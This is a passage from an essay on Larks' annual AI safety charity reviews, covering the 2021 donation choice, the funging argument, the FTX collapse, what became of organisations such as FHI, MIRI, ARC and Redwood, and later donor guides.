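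The result is hard to assess because Larks did not report how many organisations answered. The description would fit a lead of five answers to one or of fifteen to three. Some organisations declined to name anyone, and Larks regretted not promising to publish only combined results. Larks also thought that organisations with closer social ties to Larks were more likely to answer, and that the question favoured groups already well known and well connected.

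Some respondents may have named the LTFF in the hope of a grant. Larks replied that any one organisation could expect only a small share of an extra dollar given to the LTFF, and that most answers were probably honest. This is plausible, but respondents had nothing to lose by naming the LTFF, so even a small expected benefit could sway one who liked two organisations equally. Some may also have named it out of gratitude. In the second half of 2021, the LTFF gave $250,000 to BERI, $177,000 to help set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent organisation, and $25,000 to the co-founder of AI Safety Support. All three organisations appear in the review. Lightcone does too, and its founder, Oliver Habryka, was one of the LTFF's four managers, so if Lightcone named the LTFF, it was close to naming itself.

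The result also has a more innocent explanation. The two most popular answers, naming a fund and suggesting funding whatever is underfunded, both let an organisation leave the choice between its rivals to someone else. These answers suggest that many people in the field trusted the LTFF's managers, but they don't show which research group those people thought was best.

### Where Larks gave

In the encoded passage that ends the review, Larks reported giving to the LTFF and named BERI as the probable second choice, but declined to call this a recommendation. Many of the organisations that Larks thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money for their plans, and others did not disclose enough for anyone to evaluate them. The LTFF's support for individual safety researchers seemed extremely valuable to Larks, who wanted the fund to have more money than it strictly needed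 so that skilled people could count on making a career out of its grants.

This argument is unusual from someone who disliked large reserves, but it is compatible with that view because a charity can raise more money next year, whereas a researcher deciding whether to leave a job wants to know now that funding will continue. Larks also cited John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who credited the LTFF with helping to make such careers possible. Small donors could also support such researchers through the fund.

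It is less clear that the LTFF was short of money. Larks saw some of the applications the fund narrowly rejected in May and would have been happy to fund several of them, which suggests that extra donations could do some good. But Bergal and colleagues report that the fund applied to large institutions for money in the second half of 2021 so that it could afford every grant it considered good enough, and that it received two large grants at the end of the year. If that gave the fund enough money for all those grants, further donations would help the rejected applicants only if the managers also lowered their standards.

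In 2020 Larks planned significant donations to CHAI and the LTFF, and probably one to BERI. Larks chose CHAI because it seemed the most likely of the groups doing first-class technical research to benefit from more money. Open Philanthropy's grant the next month largely removed that reason, and CHAI was the only one of the three that Larks did not choose again in 2021. BERI appealed to Larks as a way to strengthen academic research while keeping it focused on existential risk, though BERI depended heavily on one person whom Larks hardly knew. In 2021 BERI was still asking the public for support and had little more than a year of runway.

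Larks chose the LTFF despite criticizing its record-keeping. On 20 December 2021, the newest grants on the fund's website were from April, although it had completed two more rounds since. The running total of its payments was out of date by about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million. The site did not mention the temporary managers who had helped choose grants that year. The fund had also begun to let people apply anonymously, which Larks thought made it harder for donors to oversee the fund. Larks had excused earlier lapses because volunteers ran the fund, but its managers could now be paid, and donors still had less accurate information than before.

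Larks gave anyway because the LTFF had shared adequate information in private. The later reports suggest that this information was mostly accurate, but they came too late for anyone choosing where to give in December. Bergal and colleagues admitted that their July report was substantially delayed, and they did not publish the report covering the end of the year until 18 August 2022. The reports contain the sort of detail a donor would want. For example, one manager, Evan Hubinger, called a $100,000 grant for a part-time PhD "quite marginal" and listed several reasons why it might be a bad idea.

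Larks also knew two of the four managers reasonably well and expected them to make good grants. Larks therefore based the donation partly on private documents and personal acquaintance, kinds of evidence Larks had advised other donors to distrust. The choice was reasonable for someone who had seen the drafts, but a reader who copied it would have been trusting Larks' word about documents the reader could not see.

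### Objections from readers

One reader asked which research organisation Larks would have chosen if funds and support groups like the LTFF and BERI had been excluded. The answer might have helped larger funders and the LTFF itself. The reader also suggested that Larks say which organisations were good enough to fund at all, or rank them. A tool for comparing options two at a time could rank the 23 organisations in fewer than 84 comparisons.

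Larks' donation shows where Larks thought a small gift would help most, not which organisation did the best research. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant to CHAI or MIRI would learn little from Larks' decision to give to neither, because their large reserves were reason enough not to donate. Larks had praised individual papers, but readers would have to guess Larks' overall view of each organisation's research. Ranking the organisations by research quality would have been more useful to such a foundation, though it would also have given Larks' undisclosed conflicts of interest more influence.

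In a comment, Owain Evans, whose work on truthful AI Larks had reviewed, challenged Larks' preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Evans proposed comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, CHAI with DeepMind and Oxford, and Open Philanthropy's research with that of FHI, GPI and CSER. Although researchers weren't assigned to these places at random, Evans thought the comparison would be informative because enough of them had worked in more than one. Evans added that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies and was among the world's top five regions for science.

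Larks doubted that such messy data could separate the effect of location from each researcher's ability. Evans mostly agreed and narrowed the question to how much better or worse Larks, after years of reading the field's work, expected a new organisation to be if it was in the Bay Area. Larks had also said, without checking, that past editions had probably supported more organisations inside the Bay Area than outside it. CHAI, the main research group Larks chose in 2020, is in Berkeley, so the preference seems to have had little effect on where the money went.

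## Why the series ended and how its judgements have held up

The 2021 edition already showed signs of strain. Larks apologised for having cut corners because of a job, other projects, family life and computer games. The field had grown, Larks had less free time, and collecting scattered facts left less time for analysis. Near the end, Larks advertised for a diligent research assistant to email organisations, look things up on websites and fill in a spreadsheet. The Centre for Effective Altruism had once briefly shown interest in helping.

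Despite the search, Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced on 30 August that there would be no edition that year and invited others to take over. The reviews took a lot of time, Larks now had many conflicts of interest, and large donors funded the field much better than they had in 2016. Larks had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

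In a later comment, Larks described the reviews as "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" whose benefit was never clear. Readers upvoted them heavily, but did the same for posts that took far less effort. Some donors said, sometimes years later, that the reviews had helped them, but they generally didn't say how much. The highlight was a report that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had mentioned the review. Larks learned of this long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman did as a result.

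### When a small gift makes no difference

A new author could have solved the problems of time and conflicts of interest. The argument about large donors was more serious because it would have applied to any author. Larks grouped organisations by their relationship with the large funders, naming Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving away some of its profits.

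Larks expected almost total funging where a big funder already supported an organisation. Funging happens when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less, so the recipient gains little or nothing. For example, if a foundation has decided to top up a charity's funding to exactly $1 million and someone else gives $10,000, the foundation gives $990,000 and the charity still has $1 million.

The foundation spends the $10,000 it has left over on whatever it would have funded next, so the donor has in effect given to the foundation. That is why Larks added that such a donor could probably support any of these organisations. In 2021, Larks had suspected something similar within a single charity, BERI, which let donors reserve their gifts for one of the university groups it served. Larks guessed that funging might be about 100% for small donors. BERI could presumably respond to a reserved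 gift by moving its other money elsewhere.

If the big funders had rejected an organisation, Larks thought a small donor who disagreed with them was quite likely to be wrong. Larks also probably couldn't help with organisations those funders had never heard of.

Total funging happens only when a funder tops a charity up to a fixed sum, and many funders don't. Suppose the foundation in the example will pay at most $800,000. The charity must then find $200,000 elsewhere, and a gift of $10,000 covers a twentieth of the gap. Such gaps are common. Some think tanks outside the United States avoid American money because they don't want to appear under foreign influence, and foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns.

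A funder may even respond to small gifts by giving more. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered the LTFF two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to a limit, so a gift of $10,000 could bring the fund $30,000. In 2021 Larks had called matching schemes for particular charities somewhat dishonest, which is a fair criticism if the funder would have given the money anyway.

Rejection by a big funder is also weaker evidence against an organisation than Larks assumed. By late 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It had stopped funding several kinds of work, including Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups such as MIRI and Lightcone. A recommender for the SFF estimated that organisations in these categories faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as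 others in that year's round. Because Good Ventures had stopped funding whole categories, a donor could support one of these organisations without claiming to judge its work better than Good Ventures could.

Larks' point about unknown organisations concerns what a reviewer can do, and a donor may know more. In the guide *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025), a blogger who has advised the SFF, urges donors to use local knowledge. The best opportunities that everyone can see probably have funding already, so the visible ones that still need money tend to be those others passed over. A donor who knows that a project lacks money only because nobody has heard of it avoids this problem. The advice fits Larks' reasoning, but it also brings back the danger that people will fund their friends.

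Zvi objects more generally to judging donations only by what the next dollar will do. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, charities gain by putting their best projects at risk, while those that run cheaply or protect their core work lose out. Larks' use of runway has some of the same problem, since it steers donors away from charities that have saved money.

Two readers thought Larks had the wrong donors in mind. Nuño Sempere, who had published evaluations of several organisations in the review, replied that few people investigated the whole field in depth. Sempere asked whether a research assistant would help, and argued that the review could now do good by changing minds at Open Philanthropy and FTX. Ozzie Gooen, a temporary manager of the LTFF in 2021, thought the review might be more useful than ever because people were making many more decisions, though Larks' time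 had also become more valuable.

This reply avoids the problem of funging, because if a foundation moves $1 million after reading a review, the full $1 million is redirected. But a review for foundations would need to be different. A foundation can ask a charity for its accounts, so it has little use for a table of reserves. It would also want to know much more about a reviewer's conflicts of interest before relying on the rest of the review.

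### The funders since 2021

In the 2021 edition, Larks expected "large and thoughtful grants" from the new FTX Foundation because it had hired Nick Beckstead, who had made grants in this area at Open Philanthropy. The grants were large. The foundation's Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, aimed to give away at least $100 million that year. Ten weeks after Larks named FTX as one of the funders that left small donors with little to do, the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Beckstead and the rest of the fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

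Larks could not have found the fraud in public documents, and professional investors with far better access missed it. The dependence on one young company in a volatile industry was easier to see. Larks based the forecast on confidence in Beckstead, whose skill at choosing grants had no bearing on whether the money was safe. The collapse also invalidated part of the argument about funging, because a gift that would have changed nothing in August might have paid someone's salary in December.

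The field then grew beyond what its remaining funders could support. Zvi (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, recalled that as an SFF recommender in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and had enough money for all the good ones. Three years later there were more than twice as many applications, generally of higher quality, and almost every applicant wanted to expand. The 2025 round had even more strong applicants. *Donation guide* (2025), last updated that June, describes AI safety as "funding-limited". Larks' account of a field with plenty of money was reasonable at the time but out of date within about two years.

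That judgement may become accurate again. Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees intend to give away about an additional $37 billion a year. That is over 500 times what Larks thought Open Philanthropy had spent on AI in 2021. Ransohoff called the sum napkin maths, and it covers every cause the donors might choose, but even 1% of it would be $370 million a year.

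Much of that money would come from Anthropic, which Larks had covered in a few lines. Larks was right that the company would not need donations. It raised its money from investors and went public in November 2026.

Larks called Anthropic highly safety-aligned because of who had founded it, before it had published anything to judge. Nobody could have been expected to foresee in 2021 how fast the company would grow, but it was easier to foresee that it would build powerful models, because several of its founders had helped to make GPT-3. Larks also held that safety research deserves less credit if it makes AI more capable. By that standard, Anthropic needed much closer scrutiny than a question about donations could provide.

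### The organisations since 2021

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford had stopped it from raising money and hiring, and in late 2023 the university's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In 2021 Larks had reported the fundraising ban, which the institute expected to end in the new year. Larks had also reported that GovAI, the institute's governance group, had left partly to be more independent of the university. Readers could therefore see the trouble in 2021, but not how it would end. They could not have seen it from the institute's runway, because the institute depended on the university's permission as well as on money.

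The closure also bears on BERI, Larks' second choice for a donation. BERI exists because universities make it hard for research groups to hire and spend, and the institute was one of its five main partners. The closure confirms that the problem was real, but it also shows the limits of BERI's help, since BERI could supply a group with staff and services but could not make a faculty keep the group open.

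In January 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The pessimism behind this change was already public in 2021, when Larks summarised Yudkowsky's bleak conversation about the future, but MIRI's decision to address a mass audience was harder to predict.

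Larks had expected public campaigns to antagonise the researchers whose agreement any useful law would need. MIRI's campaign is a poor test of that, because many of those researchers had already spoken up about the risk. In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zvi's example on the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario written for a wide audience. Larks had reviewed a technical essay by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in 2021. The American vice president read the scenario and took it seriously, though that is still far from an effective law.

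Larks' estimate of MIRI's finances proved fairly accurate. In December 2021 Larks estimated that MIRI had about five years of runway, and it held its next public fundraiser four years later. Its reserves also let it change course without first persuading its donors, which Larks had warned a rich charity might do. Someone who gave to MIRI in 2021 to support its mathematical research may have paid for part of a publicity campaign. MIRI could answer that continuing to spend the money on research it no longer believed in would have been worse.

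Larks reviewed ARC before it began its best-known work, testing whether AI models had dangerous abilities. The tests started in 2022, and in 2023 the team behind them became a separate organisation, METR. Paul Christiano left ARC in 2024 to lead safety work at the American government's AI Safety Institute. ARC kept working on theory, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) lists five pieces of work that year on ARC's main approach, an attempt to explain a network's behaviour formally enough to predict when the network will do something extreme.

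Redwood dropped the kind of project Larks had assessed it on, and by 2023 it was studying how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. That year, Gavin named Open Philanthropy as its funder and put its resources for the previous year at $5.3 million. Larks was right that Redwood didn't need small donations. The impression that its staff were talented held up better than its original plan.

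ARC, Redwood and Anthropic all became important, which counts in favour of backing people before they have results to inspect. But three successes don't settle the matter, because the 2021 start-ups that failed are much harder to remember. Larks had also expected insiders to fund new organisations first and the public to take over later, but the public hardly did so for these three, because large funders and investors stayed.

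CHAI changed less. It still employed researchers in 2025, when one of its postdocs published *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025). Open Philanthropy's five-year grant, the main reason Larks had stopped giving to CHAI, was due to run out around the start of 2026. A donor using the 2021 figures after that would have been counting money that CHAI had probably spent.

The LTFF, where Larks did give, ran seriously short of money in 2023, which led to the matching offer. The shortage made Larks' hope that the LTFF would be amply funded look optimistic. It also strengthened the case for the donation, since money given early would have been most useful once grants became scarce. Gavin still listed the LTFF as a place to give in late 2023.

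### Who took over

A reader on LessWrong told Larks of an informal commitment to continue the series and asked when the next edition would be due. Larks suggested mid-December, in time for the American giving season, but no 2022 edition appears to have followed. Someone at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, later offered Larks a reward for the past reviews and payment for reports on 2022 and 2023, which suggests that nobody had yet written those reports.

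Another reader told Larks that the donation advice had never mattered to them. This reader used the reviews to catch up on missed research, and told beginners to pick a dozen papers that sounded interesting. Thomas and Eli likewise listed the series in 2022 among earlier overviews of the field. A successor to Larks' surveys of research appeared quite quickly.

In 2023 Gavin and collaborators published the first of a yearly series of "shallow reviews", which index research by agenda, meaning a line of work with a shared aim. An agenda qualified if Gavin had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Each entry gives a short theory of how the work might help, along with names, estimated staff, funders and published criticisms. The 2023 review left out governance. Gavin wrote that, unlike Larks' reviews, it was not mainly meant to direct donations, and he warned readers to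 expect more than ten errors.

Larks missed infra-Bayesianism by searching through organisations. Sorting by agenda fixes this, and the 2025 edition has an entry for the learning-theoretic agenda, the programme to which the theory belongs. However, the sorted review has less depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises 800 links, and its authors spent about two hours on each entry. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry, found that the titles listed for its work did not exist and that one supposed critique linked to a placeholder address. Asked separately about AI assistance, the authors said that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models.

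Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for that edition. This comes close to what Sempere had proposed, since the largest funder now supports a survey of the whole field. It also makes the survey depend on the funder whose choices most need an outside check, a problem Larks had pointed out in 2021.

Donors now have several guides, but none does quite what Larks did. Zvi sorts organisations by cause, confidence and how much money they could use, with the top band starting at about $2 million. Like Larks, Zvi silently omits groups that seem a poor use of money. Zvi's first choice was Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding, and Zvi disclosed a seat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation. Donors have to decide whether Good Ventures or Zvi is mistaken, and Larks thought small donors in that situation should defer to the foundation.

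Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, comes closest to Larks' format, with short yearly reviews of organisations that lead to a personal donation, but concentrates on policy and advocacy, the work Larks trusted least in 2021. *Donation guide* advises people with less than an hour to spare to give to a fund and let its managers choose where the money goes. Coefficient Giving also publishes its staff's suggestions for individual donors each year.

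Larks' financial table has proved harder to replace. GiveWiki, a platform that ranks projects for donors, said it could hardly take funding gaps into account because its donation data were so incomplete. It asked readers to check that a project was actually raising money. Larks had collected the figures in the table by emailing each organisation, and had sought an assistant for this work in the 2021 edition.

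A 2026 proposal, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, would give donors forecasts as a firmer guide than one reviewer's opinion of a project. Forecasters estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented step that takes significant resources and relies on the project's new work. Such uptake doesn't show that the project did good, a limitation noted in the proposal, since an influential group can adopt a bad idea. But anyone can check the forecast when the date arrives, whereas Larks' verdict that a paper was excellent could never be checked that way.
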